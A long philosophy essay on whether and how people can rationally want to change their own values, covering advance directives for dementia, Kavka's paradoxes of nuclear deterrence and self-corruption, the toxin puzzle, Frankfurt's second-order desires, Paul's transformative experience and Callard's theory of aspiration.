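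Her conclusion is only about what is good for Rupina. She takes no position on whether doctors should obey the directive, and she allows that respect for Rupina's autonomy might require it. Withholding the antibiotics would achieve the earlier Rupina's end but would be worse for the present Rupina, while treating her would benefit her but defeat that end. The earlier Rupina's wish is not contradictory either way, because the doctors can achieve her end even though the present Rupina no longer shares it.

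Some people write directives for reasons other than the later patient's benefit. Byers quotes the lawyer Norman Cantor, who says he cares "mightily about posthumous recollections" of his personality. Doctors could serve that end without doing the later Cantor any good, so the nonalienness principle doesn't count against it. But the principle does mean that the doctors couldn't claim to be acting for the later Cantor's benefit, and his earlier wish about how others remember him would have to outweigh the contentment of the man he had become.

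Rejecting an end is also different from forgetting it. The Russian considers his old ideals and gives them up, while Rupina's wish fades as her memory fails. *Dementia, Advance Directives, and Second‐Order Volitions* (2026) argues that the earlier person's preferences should usually prevail, especially when the later one can no longer form second-order volitions, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for wishes about which of one's own desires should move one to act. On this view, someone who cannot form such volitions cannot meaningfully reject their old commitments. By that standard, the Russian has a much better claim to release his wife than Rupina has to cancel her directive.

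Hawkins, by contrast, thinks the reason for a change makes no difference to what is good for someone. Her example is Fariya, who once longed to publish her poems but has become an ambitious critic and would now find their publication embarrassing. Publishing them would harm her, and Hawkins thinks it would do her no good even if she had merely lost the ability to care about them. This is plausible as a claim about benefit, but whether the earlier person had the authority to decide is a separate question. For that question, it may well matter that Fariya can say she has changed her mind, while Rupina can say only that she is afraid to die.

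## Can it be rational to want a worse character for the sake of a good end?

The reformer thinks it is wrong to ruin a colleague's career, but she wishes she were someone who would do it without a qualm. Suppose that she would survive the change and still want to close the prison. Some writers on threats have described situations in which a sensible person would want to be less rational, and a good person might even have a duty to become less good. These cases are relevant to her wish, which may look perverse because people do not normally try to reason worse or become wicked if they are sensible and good.

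### The armed robber

Parfit took an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling in which an armed man breaks into my house and says he will kill my children unless I give him the gold in my safe. The blog post *Rational Irrationality* (2005) quotes Parfit's description of a way out. I take a drug that makes me entirely irrational, reel about the room and tell the man that I love my children, so would he please kill them. When he tortures me, I cry out, "This is agony. So please go on." The man is now powerless, because neither threats nor pain can make me open the safe.

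Taking the drug was rational because it gave my children their best chance, though begging for more torture was not. When I swallowed the drug, I did not want to beg. I wanted the robber to see that nothing he did would get him the gold. The plan is dangerous because I might hurt the children myself before the drug wears off, but every other plan may be worse.

The drug makes me irrational for an evening, whereas the reformer wants to change her values, perhaps permanently, and would be giving up some of her virtue.

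### When a threat has to be sincere

Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, asked whether it could be right for a good person to make himself morally worse. In his main example, a nation with a nuclear-armed rival believes that only a threat to strike back will prevent an attack, and that the threat will work only if it is sincere, because leaks or spies would expose a bluff. Striking back after an attack would punish the leaders who ordered it and keep them from ruling the postwar world. But it would kill many millions of innocent civilians, and the fallout might destroy the human race.

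Kavka calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. A defender is in one if he reasonably and correctly believes four things:

- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, he probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it occurs.
- This intention would very probably prevent the offence.
- Both the offence and the retaliation would do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offence or less.
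- If the offence occurred anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Nine years later, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka replaced the comparison between the two harms with a broader test. Under this test, the likely costs and benefits together must substantially favour having the intention. He thought such situations would be rare, because bluffing usually has a good chance of success. Bluffing is likely to fail if the defender is a bad liar or faces a shrewd opponent who knows him well, or if a whole group has to make the decision.

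An intention to retaliate may be worth having. Suppose, for example, that an attack would do 100 units of harm and retaliation would add 80.

| | Chance of an attack | Harm if the attack comes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defender does not intend to retaliate | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| The defender sincerely intends to retaliate | 2% | 100 + 80 = 180 | 3.6 |

The intention would be worth having even if it worked much less well. If it left a 27% chance of an attack, the expected harm would be 48.6, still less than 50. But once an attack has happened, these probabilities no longer matter. The defender can leave the total harm at 100 by doing nothing or raise it to 180 by retaliating, so he should do nothing.

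Some people think that certain acts are wrong whatever they would prevent, so they don't judge what is right by expected harm alone. Kavka tries to accommodate them by assuming only that one should do the most useful thing when a great deal of harm is at stake, people will probably suffer serious injustice otherwise, and the risk of committing an act such as deliberately killing the innocent is at most small. In the example that risk is 2%.

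Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This conclusion, the first of his three paradoxes, contradicts what he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The principle fits ordinary cases well. If a man is loading his gun to shoot his neighbour when the neighbour dies of a heart attack, we think the man as bad as a murderer. He is hardly better if he meant to shoot only if the neighbour insulted him again, and the neighbour never did.

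Kavka thinks deterrent intentions are different because of their purpose. The defender forms the intention to retaliate so that he will never have occasion to. He may have no desire to retaliate and a strong desire not to. Most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, but this one affects the enemy's behaviour whether or not the defender acts on it. Kavka calls such effects autonomous.

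James Sterba objects that a gunman who threatens to shoot you for your money also hopes his threat will work, yet still does wrong in forming the intention to shoot. Kavka replies that the gunman isn't preventing a serious injustice. He changes the story so that you stole the money from the gunman, who can pay for an emergency operation to save his child's life only by taking it back at gunpoint. It is then no longer clear that forming the intention is wrong. Some readers will still condemn the father, and probably the defender too, but Sterba's original example doesn't show that they are right.

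The American Catholic bishops faced the same difficulty in a pastoral letter. As Kavka reads it, the letter condemns the use of nuclear weapons, accepts nuclear deterrence within limits, and keeps the Wrongful Intentions Principle. Those positions are inconsistent if deterrence requires a sincere intention to use the weapons.

### The prison of virtue

According to Kavka's second paradox, a defender who accepts Kavka's argument and wants to form the intention to retaliate can't do so if he is both good and rational. Kavka describes him as a captive in "the prison of his own virtue". The defender knows that after an attack he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. If those reasons don't decide the matter for him, he is not a good man. If he thinks they do decide it but is still disposed to retaliate, he is not rational.

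The defender could swear to himself that he will strike back, but for Kavka this is only an attempt to form the intention. To intend an act rationally, a person has to see reasons for doing it, and the defender sees reasons only for having the intention.

Kavka's toxin puzzle illustrates the difficulty. Some rich strangers show you a toxin that would make you ill for a day. They will pay you a million dollars in the morning if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink it the next afternoon. They can tell whether you have the intention, but you don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. By the afternoon you will already have been paid, and drinking will only make you ill. Since you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink.

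A vengeful man has no such trouble with retaliation, because he wants to punish the attackers however much that harms other people. So he can form the intention to retaliate, which is the right thing to do, while a better man can't. This contradicts the common belief that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation.

Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, rejects this part of Kavka's view. He argues that a fully rational person can form and keep a deterrent intention while knowing that it commits her to an irrational act, and he thinks much the same argument applies to a morally good person. If he is right, the defender can protect his country without becoming any worse, so he has no need to wish for a worse character. But the toxin puzzle suggests that most of us couldn't form such an intention just by deciding to.

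### The defender's future selves

If the defender can't intend to retaliate, perhaps somebody else can retaliate for him. Theorists of conflict had already suggested that he could make his threat credible by handing control of the weapons to people eager to punish, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka calls these retaliation-agents and adds a third class, the defender's own future selves. If the defender has no suitable deputy or machine, he may have to turn himself into someone willing to retaliate.

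On this view, the defender has to assess his later self as he would a candidate for the post, and he finds that he expects to be too kind for it. Giving the post to a deputy or machine with different aims has its own dangers, but the defender may be able to dismiss the deputy or switch off the machine. If he changes his own character instead, he may no longer see anything to correct.

The defender can't change his values just by choosing to, so he has to start a process that he hopes will change them, such as a programme of re-education. Kavka compares him with a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college in the hope of picking up his classmates' hard-working habits. Many people do this kind of thing, usually to improve themselves, but the defender hopes to end up caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka calls this self-corruption, and his third paradox is that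 it could be morally right for a rational and good person to attempt it.

The defender's risk is like that of a mild-mannered boy who joins a violent street gang and may become someone who kills deliberately. It differs from the risk taken by someone who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger and may kill a pedestrian by accident. The defender's new character may also lead him to do other terrible things, and Kavka limits his claim to cases in which the combined risk is small. If the vengeful man in the invented example picks so many quarrels that the chance of an attack is 30%, the expected harm is 54, and the country would have been safer if he had stayed good.

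Kavka argues that a good man can bluff while he tries to corrupt himself, and fall back on the bluff if he fails. This answers the objection that he would probably fail, and so would do better just to bluff. Suppose that in the example bluffing does no good and only one attempt at self-corruption in ten succeeds. The expected harm still falls from 50 to about 45 (0.1 × 3.6 + 0.9 × 50 = 45.4), so even a small chance of success is valuable when so many lives are at stake. Kavka also considers a defender who is already vengeful, for whom it might be wrong to reform because he would lose the intention that prevents the attack.

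Kavka admits that these conclusions are hard to accept. Most of us think it wrong to make ourselves less virtuous on purpose, and we don't regard looking after our own virtue as just one duty among many. He describes three people who respond differently to a Special Deterrent Situation:

- One man refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen. We respect his love of virtue but suspect that he cares too much about his own purity.
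- A second man corrupts himself and prevents the disaster. We admire him for the sacrifice, but wonder how virtuous he was if he could go bad.
- A third man tries his best to corrupt himself and fails, because his virtue goes too deep.

Kavka thinks we are inclined to admire the third man most. But if the disaster happens after all, the third man has saved no more lives than the first.

Thomas Nagel objects that the idea is incoherent. In *War and Massacre* (1972), he argues that the moral limits on warfare don't depend simply on their usefulness. In a passage that Kavka quotes, Nagel says that nobody can justifiably sacrifice his moral integrity for a worthy end, because if the sacrifice were justified, he would be acting as he should and so would preserve his integrity.

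Kavka agrees that this would follow if a person could lose virtue only by doing wrong, since one act can't be both justified and wrong. But a person can also lose virtue by starting a process that later makes him worse. Starting it may be right even though the character it produces is bad. Similarly, a pianist who burns her hands pulling a child out of a fire may have been right to do it, but her hands are still burned. When the defender enrols in his programme of re-education, he may have all the integrity Nagel could require. A year later he is ready to kill millions of people for revenge, even though he had good reasons for enrolling.

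Kavka's final suggestion is to limit the Wrongful Intentions Principle so that it doesn't apply to deterrent intentions of this kind. He still holds that such an intention is an intention to do wrong, and that there is something wrong with the character of anyone who has it. He denies only that forming the intention must be wrong.

### Does a rational intention make the act rational?

In a 1984 paper about rationality rather than morality, David Gauthier agreed with Kavka that forming the intention to retaliate can be rational. But unlike Kavka, he argued that carrying it out must then be rational too, even though retaliating does more harm than good by the defender's own standards. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, explains that on this theory an act is rational if forming the intention to do it was the best way to promote one's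 aims. A rational defender could then form the intention without corrupting his reason.

David Lewis, in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), replies that Gauthier has treated two acts as one. The defender forms an intention to retaliate and may later carry it out. Lewis judges the two acts separately and sees no inconsistency in calling the first right and the second wrong. He finds it sad that the right act may cause the wrong one.

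Lewis also suggests a better argument for Gauthier's side. To give myself the intention to retaliate, I have to give myself something that will move me to do it, presumably a desire. Once I have that desire, retaliating will satisfy it, so retaliating will be rational. Lewis answers that it will be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire conflicts with nearly everything else I want and acting on it doesn't serve my desires as a whole.

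This answer depends on how much of the defender's old outlook is left. If he wants revenge but still cares about innocent people, his desires conflict and Lewis is right. But the re-education programme may have worked so well that he no longer cares about them. Kavka recognises that retaliation could then be an effective means to the man's ends. It would still be wrong, because morality forbids killing innocent people for revenge even if instrumental rationality does not.

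Gauthier objected that the usual view makes us call one agent both rational and irrational. Kavka sees no difficulty in this, because the agent is rational at one time and irrational at another. Gauthier also thought that a rational person judges an act by the plan it belongs to. Kavka agrees that plans are useful, but says that a sensible person changes them when she learns something important, and the defender has learned that his threat has failed.

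Gauthier also argued that people who were ready to retaliate would do better on average. Kavka imagines an eccentric billionaire who gives fortunes to everyone with a certain irrational trait, and to nobody else. It might then be rational to acquire the trait, but the trait would be no less irrational. Likewise, he says, even if you somehow formed the intention to drink the toxin and were paid, it would be silly to drink it in the afternoon. Parfit (2001) makes a similar point about trustworthiness. It may be rational and in my interests to become a person who keeps his promises, but it doesn't follow that it is rational to keep a promise when I know that doing so will be worse for me.

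Gauthier worried that if it were not rational to retaliate, no rational agent could form the intention to retaliate when he needs it. Kavka replies that a rational agent can form it by first making himself less rational. He jokes that reading Gauthier might have this effect, if Gauthier's theory is false but persuasive.

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) changed his mind about retaliation. As MacIntosh explains the new theory, it is rational to form an intention only if I expect that carrying it out will leave me better off than if I had never formed it. A threat to retaliate fails this test, because a defender who carries it out ends with 180 units of harm, when he could have had 100 by neither threatening nor retaliating. The intention to drink the toxin seems to pass, since a million dollars and a day's sickness are better than neither. MacIntosh points out that, oddly, a person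 who hates harm and can reduce the risk of it only by sincerely threatening to retaliate can't rationally make the threat.

MacIntosh's own solution is close to the reformer's wish. He thinks that when forming such an intention would serve my aim, I should rationally first replace that aim with one that carrying out the intention would serve. The defender would stop trying to minimise harm and come to care about retaliating. If the attack then came, retaliating would be rational because it would serve his new aim. Many philosophers will think this is bad faith, but MacIntosh argues at length that they are mistaken. Even if he is right about rationality, retaliating would completely defeat the defender's old aim of keeping harm low.

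### The Devil's bargain

An act can be right even if it leads the same person to act wrongly later, and we may want to know what to think of that person. Lewis imagines the crews of American missiles and submarines who have formed the intention to retaliate because their country needs them to have it. They benefit everyone they protect, and they are ready to commit a massacre that would achieve nothing. Lewis calls such a man "a strange mixture of good and evil" and thinks nothing more needs saying. Someone conducting a last judgement would have to send the whole man to Heaven or Hell, but the rest of us can admire his patriotism and detest his readiness to massacre people.

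If the man has deliberately corrupted himself, he is even easier to judge, because he was good at first and is evil now. Lewis finds this case artificial and thinks people are more likely to put off improving themselves, so that good and evil are mixed in them all along. The reformer might do something similar if she noticed a cruel streak in herself and let it grow because it was useful at work.

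Lewis compares self-corruption with a bargain with the Devil. You give the Devil your soul, and in return he saves seven other people who would probably have been damned. If salvation matters more than anything else, you have made the greatest sacrifice possible. But the Devil insists on a truly damned soul, so you will not suffer in Hell with a pure heart. You will hate God like the others there, and on the Christian view there is nothing worse to be. It seems you will be both a hero and one of the damned.

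Lewis advises Christians to say that the case is bogus. The Devil has no power to give or refuse salvation, so nobody will ever have to decide whether to accept his offer. Lewis says Kavka's paradox is also bogus when applied to real nuclear weapons. After a large attack, a commander would not know how much of his country was left, what the enemy still had, or whether a counterattack might stop the war. He could never know that retaliation would serve no purpose but revenge. So he can intend to retaliate only if it would be right, and only as far as it would be right. Lewis thinks the prospect of even that much retaliation would be enough to deter any enemy.

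Kavka is less sure, because even if existing enemies are cautious, a country also needs to deter a reckless leader who comes to power later, perhaps before anyone has noticed how reckless he is. If a more restrained threat made war more likely, it could put more enemy civilians in danger. Kavka concludes that nobody knows whether nuclear deterrence requires an intention to do wrong. He and Lewis agree that it could be right to form such an intention, but disagree about how likely it is that anyone will ever need to.

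Lewis's doubt also applies to smaller cases. A person who believes that only a worse character will get her what she wants may not have found another way to get it. She should look hard for one before making a change she might never want to reverse.

### Having the values without acting on them

Kavka's argument shows that someone can want a later self to have values he condemns without wanting that self to act on them. The defender wants his later self to be ready to retaliate but hopes it never does, and in the invented example there is a 98% chance that it won't. His later self may not share this hope, since a man who has learned to love revenge might be disappointed when no attack comes.

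Part of the reformer's wish fits this description. Her colleagues know that she backs down when anyone raises their voice, so they wouldn't believe a bluff. But if she really were willing to ruin their careers, they might give way at once, and nobody would lose a job. So she can want to be someone who would ruin their careers and still not want anyone's career to end. Kavka's argument is about deterring an attack, but he extends it to all "problematic intentions", which do good if someone has them and harm if she carries them out. But his moral premise covers only cases in which a great deal of harm is at stake, so the reformer would have to show that the prison is bad enough.

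Her other methods, by contrast, work only if someone carries them out. A private letter can't embarrass anyone until somebody leaks it, and being willing to mislead a committee doesn't win its vote. She would therefore want her later self to do the things she now condemns, and Kavka's argument doesn't help her. If the prisoners' suffering makes it right to mislead the committee, a good person could do it, and the reformer needs steadier nerves rather than worse values. If misleading the committee would still be wrong, she is wishing for someone to do wrong on her behalf, and it is no less wrong if that person is herself.

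## Can I want values that I do not yet have?

Kavka's defender sees nothing good in revenge and wants to love it only because a vengeful man is better at preventing attacks. More often, people want new values because they suspect that those values are better than their own. A man who falls asleep at the opera may wish he loved it, and the cruel warder may wish he cared about the prisoners again. There is an argument that such wishes can't be rational:

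1. I can rationally want a value only if I have a reason to want it.
2. If I see what is good about the value, I already hold it, so there is nothing left to want.
3. If I don't see what is good about it, I have no reason to want it.
4. So I can't rationally want a value that I don't already hold.

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) adapts a related puzzle from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If my new values follow from those I already have, I am only working out what I was already committed to. If they don't follow, I may change, but I don't bring the change about. Her puzzle is about whether people can create their own values, which is harder than wanting them. The man at the opera, for example, would be content to wake up one morning loving Verdi without any effort.

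Step 2 is false, because valuing something is different from believing that it is valuable. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, takes this distinction from Samuel Scheffler and others. Most of us believe that opera, public transport and nursery education are valuable, but nobody can care personally about everything of value. Someone who values opera also tends to act and feel in certain ways, such as saving up for tickets and minding when the local company closes. The man who falls asleep may share all her beliefs about opera but not her love of it, so he can still want to love it.

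Step 3 is harder to answer, but first we need to know how someone can reflect on his own indifference and want to be different.

### Wanting to want

Frankfurt gave the standard account in a 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. His example is a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. The physician wants to have the craving, but he may not want to take the drug at all. He might even make sure he couldn't get any if the craving came.

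Someone with a second-order volition wants a desire to move him to act, which is more than wanting to have the desire. Frankfurt's example is a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to determine what he does. Frankfurt argues that this man must already want to concentrate, at least a little, because he couldn't coherently want a desire to move him if he didn't have it. Frankfurt's physician, who only wants to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients, doesn't need to have the craving already.

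The reformer's wish for steadier nerves is a second-order volition. She already wants to stand up to a colleague who shouts at her, but is usually too afraid to. If she wants to be ready to ruin careers only so that people will believe her threats, she is more like the physician, because she wants a desire that she hopes never to satisfy. But if she wants that desire to move her to act, Frankfurt's argument implies that she already has some wish to ruin her colleagues' careers, as she may after ten years of obstruction.

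Frankfurt mentions a possible exception in a footnote. Suppose A admires B so much that he wants to be moved by whatever desire moves B, without knowing what it is. It doesn't follow that A already has that desire. Beckham's admirer might easily be like A. Wishes about the future raise the same doubt, because the warder can hope that pity will move him one day even if he feels none now. So Frankfurt's claim is most plausible when someone wants one of his present desires to prevail over another.

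In the same collection, Gary Watson objects that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If an addict craves a drug and also wants not to crave it, Watson sees no reason why the second desire should be more truly the addict's own than the first. The addict might not care which of his second-order desires wins, and a third-order desire would only raise the question again. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit himself so decisively to a desire that no further question arises, but Watson finds it arbitrary to stop there. He looks instead to a person's values, the ends and principles she would give in a cool and honest moment as her idea of a good life. He says we usually ask first which action is most worth doing, and only then want to be moved by the desire to do it.

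Watson adds that a person can reject some of her ends only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. If she rejected them all, she would have no standpoint left. So she can want a very different character only if something she now values counts in favour of the change. The warder can want his pity back without already feeling it if, for example, he still loves his wife and is ashamed of what she sees in him.

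Even then, judging that I ought to value something doesn't make me value it. Callard gives the example of a woman who realises that, as a feminist, she ought to care about a kind of political activism, but who still feels cold towards it. Callard takes such cases to show that people don't create new values in themselves by approving or disapproving of what they are. But the woman's wish to care makes sense, because she has a reason to care and doesn't yet. She can also try to change, much as a person who values her health may join a gym hoping to come to like exercise. Callard calls this self-cultivation.

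The feminist and the woman at the gym both know what they would gain. Other people want, or at least consider, a change whose value they can't yet judge.

### The vampire and the parent

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) describes an extreme case of this in *The Transformative Experience*, a talk based on her work on such choices. She imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. You would be immortal, fast and strong, and you would drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends and relatives have all become vampires and tell you it is the best thing ever. But you can't find out what it is like without becoming one yourself.

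Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes a person both epistemically and personally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that an epistemic transformation teaches her what something is like when she couldn't have learned it otherwise. A personal transformation changes central features of her outlook, such as her main preferences and goals. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is probably only an epistemic transformation. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child, which she thinks usually transforms a person in both ways.

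Such experiences are a problem for expected value, the usual way of calculating whether a choice is worth making. Like expected harm, it weights outcomes by their probability, but it counts gains as well as losses. The encyclopedia's example is a $100 bet on a football team that has a 50% chance of winning, where a win would bring a $105 profit. The expected value is 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100 = $2.50, so the bet is worth taking for someone who wants to maximise expected value.

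According to Paul, a woman deciding whether to have a child can't fill in the same formula, because the value of being a parent depends largely on what it would be like for her, which she doesn't know. A more cautious rule, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, doesn't help, because she would still have to rank the outcomes.

Because the transformation is also personal, she may value sleep, work and freedom differently as a parent. Even if she could predict every detail of her life, she would still need to know which preferences to judge it by. Richard Pettigrew has proposed a method for combining the preferences of a person's different selves. If the change were deep enough, the old argument about becoming someone else would also apply, and self-interest might give her no guidance. According to the encyclopedia, Chan makes this objection to Pascal's Wager, the argument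 that the prospect of infinite happiness makes it rational to try to believe in God.

Many of Paul's critics think people know more about parenthood than she allows. Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Sharadin points out that many philosophy graduate students already know what it is like to be short of money and sleep. Kind thinks a person with a good imagination can start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining being a parent.

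Paul replied to Harman that someone with enough similar experience may already have undergone the transformation, in which case having a child would not be transformative for her. This reply preserves Paul's definition but makes it apply to fewer people, because anyone who had helped to bring up a child could weigh up parenthood in the ordinary way. Paul's argument works better for a woman who has been deaf from birth and is considering an operation that would let her hear, because she has no similar experience.

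Other critics deny that we need to know what an experience is like to estimate its value. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) give this answer to Paul's argument about parenthood in *Expecting the Unexpected*. In their example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, everybody who looks into a mystery box has a good experience but can't describe it, so it is plainly rational to look. McKinnon gives the example of a trans person whose depression is so severe that staying as she is puts her at risk of suicide. She may not know what life after transition will be like, but the alternative is bad enough to make transitioning rational.

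Paul answers that these people aren't basing their choice on what the experience would be like for them. She thinks that in personal decisions, such as whether to become a parent, people want to choose authentically, by judging for themselves the value of the future they imagine instead of relying on other people's ratings. But she thereby concedes that the choice may be rational, and objects only that it is not the kind of choice most people hope to make.

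Other people's ratings of an experience can mislead you. In an example based on the work of Sarah Moss, half of those who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't assume that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is a half. Likewise, a prospective parent may belong to a group for whom parenthood usually turns out differently and not know that the group exists. The vampires' reports have a further weakness, because vampires judge their lives by vampire values, and you are trying to decide whether to acquire those values.

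In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul proposed that the woman ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and what sort of person she would become, rather than ask how good parenthood would be. If she wants to find out, she can have the child for the sake of that discovery, and if she doesn't, she can reasonably stay childless. Either way, she relies on something she values now and doesn't have to guess her later preferences.

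This proposal also partly answers step 3, because it gives someone a reason to accept new values before she sees what is good about them. But she would have the same reason whatever the values were. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) points out that war may make some people kinder and more generous and others harsher and more callous. A man who enlists just to find out how war will change him gets what he wanted either way, so his curiosity gives him no reason to prefer becoming kind to becoming callous. The man at the opera, by contrast, wants to love opera in particular.

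### The music student

Callard developed her theory of aspiration for people who want to acquire a value but don't yet fully understand what is good about it. Her main example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, mentions that the student has to work at staying awake. If someone asks the student why she is there, she can't give a music lover's answer, since she doesn't yet hear what a music lover hears.

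The student acts for what Callard calls a proleptic reason, from a Greek word for anticipation. As she explained in an interview with Richard Marshall, the reason has a "proximate face", which appeals to what the student already cares about, such as a good grade or a reputation for being cultured. It also has a "distal face", the love of music she hopes to have later. A student who cared only about the grade could stop listening after the exam, but Callard's student is embarrassed that she needs the grade to keep her going and is trying to become someone who doesn't need it.

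So step 3 overlooks the student who sees some of what is good about music but knows that she sees it poorly. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that more familiar kinds of reason can't take the place of proleptic reasons, because the student knows that her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it.

Her grasp of the value also improves over time. In another review, *Aspiration*, Thomason describes how Callard applies this to parenthood. Future parents imagine having children, try to learn about it and watch other people's children with an eye to having their own, unlike the vampire, who makes the change without such preparation. When they say "let's go for it", they are already in the middle of a longer process. A couple who have spent two years looking after their nieces at weekends may therefore have a good deal to base their decision on, even if they can't quantify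 it.

Callard uses the same idea to solve her puzzle about self-creation. The puzzle rests on the assumption that the earlier self's values determine what the later self should be like. Callard reverses this and makes the later self the standard for judging the earlier self's efforts. The student looks up to the listener she is trying to become. Callard says that the causes can all lie in the past and present, so this doesn't require a person who doesn't exist yet to influence the student now. The student's own desires bring her to class and keep her there. The later listener is only the standard for whether those desires and efforts are on the right track, just as a correct translation is the standard for a draft even if nobody has produced one yet.

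The most recent detailed criticism is in Wolfson's *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (2024). Wolfson agrees that Callard has noticed something real but finds her theory of it "more baffling than enlightening". He complains that her aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no desire to engage in them. Real music students often do have this desire. A girl who hears a cello through an open window, likes it and wants to hear more has an ordinary desire that can lead her into a lifetime of music without any new kind of reason.

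Callard would probably reply that the girl's pleasure in one tune is still far from what a musician values. But the wish to love music doesn't depend on which of them is right. If Callard is right, the student's partial grasp gives her a special kind of reason. If Wolfson is right, people who take up music usually already like it somewhat, which gives them an ordinary reason. Neither view supports the claim that the student must either value music fully or have no reason to want to.

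### Ambition, self-corruption and conversion

Callard contrasts aspiration with ambition. An ambitious person already knows, or thinks she knows, exactly why her goal is worth reaching. In the interview with Marshall, Callard's examples are people who want to become president, bring about world peace or make a million dollars. If they succeed, they will value what they achieved in the same way they did before. Ambition can turn into aspiration, as when a woman takes up medicine for the salary and gradually finds that she has a lot to learn about what makes it worth doing.

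Kavka's self-corruption differs from aspiration, although the defender does set out to acquire values that he doesn't have. He already knows what he wants them for, and he doesn't expect to learn that revenge was good all along. If his re-education teaches him to love revenge, he won't have come closer to anything that he now regards as worth understanding. He could also get the same result from a drug or a brain operation, whereas the music student has to do the listening herself.

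Aspiration is harder to separate from a conversion that goes wrong. Suppose a lonely young man joins a political movement for the company. The other members seem to care about justice more deeply than he does, and he is ashamed that he looks forward mainly to the supper after meetings. So he reads the books, copies the older members and makes himself attend when he would rather stay at home. Five years later he despises everyone outside the movement and helps to beat up a man who has left it. He says he used to be blind and has finally learned what loyalty is.

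The convert's first year may have felt just like the music student's. He too had one motive he was embarrassed by and another he only half understood. But Callard holds that "we cannot become bad by aspiring", because aspiring is a way of learning values, and nobody can learn what isn't so. She would say that the convert is responsible for failing to aspire out of his bad values and into good ones. He would be less responsible if he had grown up in a harsh or abusive environment.

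This is consistent as a definition. We don't say that a man has learned that the earth is flat, however hard he studied to reach that conclusion. But the definition is little help to someone deciding whether to join, since he can't yet tell whether the value is real. It would also be odd if the music student had been rational and the convert irrational when each had the same grounds for trusting their teachers. It seems fairer to say that the convert may have been reasonable at first but mistaken, since people can reasonably believe things that are false.

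His later conviction doesn't show that he was right, because successful indoctrination would produce it too. So the later self can't be the standard merely because it comes later. Callard doesn't claim that it is. She requires the value to be real, so the young man needs some way of checking before he has the new values. His best checks are the values he already has and isn't trying to replace. He can ask whether the movement lets him go on seeing friends who disagree with it, and whether its members are honest with him and decent to people who are no use to them. The music student can lose interest and leave without anyone threatening her. If the movement punishes doubt, the young man has a reason to stay away, even though he doesn't yet fully understand what its members value.

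### What present values can support

These cases suggest that a present value can support a wish for a new one in several ways, and that the support isn't always for the new value itself. The feminist's existing commitments give her a reason she can see to care about activism. The music student also has a reason to love music itself, but it is weaker because she might be wrong about what she will find. The defender and Frankfurt's physician have reasons to want a certain desire only for its effects, so those reasons would disappear if something else had the same effects. Someone who chooses for the sake of discovery has a reason to find out what she will come to value, whatever that turns out to be.

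The reformer may have more than one kind of reason for wishing to be ruthless. If she believes ruthlessness is simply a vice, she can want it only as a means. But she may have begun to suspect that some of her consideration for colleagues is really fear of being disliked, and that a harder woman in another department better understands what officials owe prisoners. She could then want to learn from that woman without yet knowing which of her own scruples she would keep. This would be aspiration if there really were something to learn. She would also have the same reason as the young convert to watch how the harder woman treats people who can't help or harm her.

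A person has no reason to want new values if they see nothing good in them, expect nothing useful from them and aren't curious about them. Suppose someone offers me a pill that would make me care more about collecting bottle tops than about my family. I might feel a passing urge to take it, but I have no reason to unless something I care about now counts in its favour. The delight I would later take in my collection gives me a reason only if I already care about that delight.

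## Whose values should judge a choice that will change my values?

The verdict on the bottle tops took for granted that my present concerns decide whether to swallow the pill. If my later concerns decided instead, the pill might look excellent, because I would love my collection and could easily add to it. Bricker, in *Prudence*, holds that whether a man was prudent depends on his own concept of the good, but he adds that this concept keeps changing as the man does. So we still have to say which of his concepts should decide. There are four main candidates:

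- the values a person has when she chooses
- the values she will have when the results arrive
- a weighted combination of the values she has at different times
- values that hold whatever anyone happens to prefer

### Ideals that one now rejects

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel imagines a young man who lives for sex, risk and strong emotions but expects that in twenty years he will care about security, wealth and status. Nagel thinks the man could respond in two ways. He might be so sure that his later values are worthless that he gives them no weight. Or he might treat both sets of values as preferences and follow a higher principle, "Live in the life-style of your choice", which would give him a reason to keep open the option of a respectable life.

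Parfit uses this example against the theory that a rational person does whatever makes his whole life go best. If a life goes best when it fulfils the person's desires, this theory implies that the young man should give his later desires as much weight as his present ones. He should then hesitate to sign a petition that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. Parfit thinks this can't be right when the desires rest on value judgements, because the young man would have to give what he finds contemptible the same weight as what he finds justified. Parfit calls this clearly irrational and perhaps even logically impossible.

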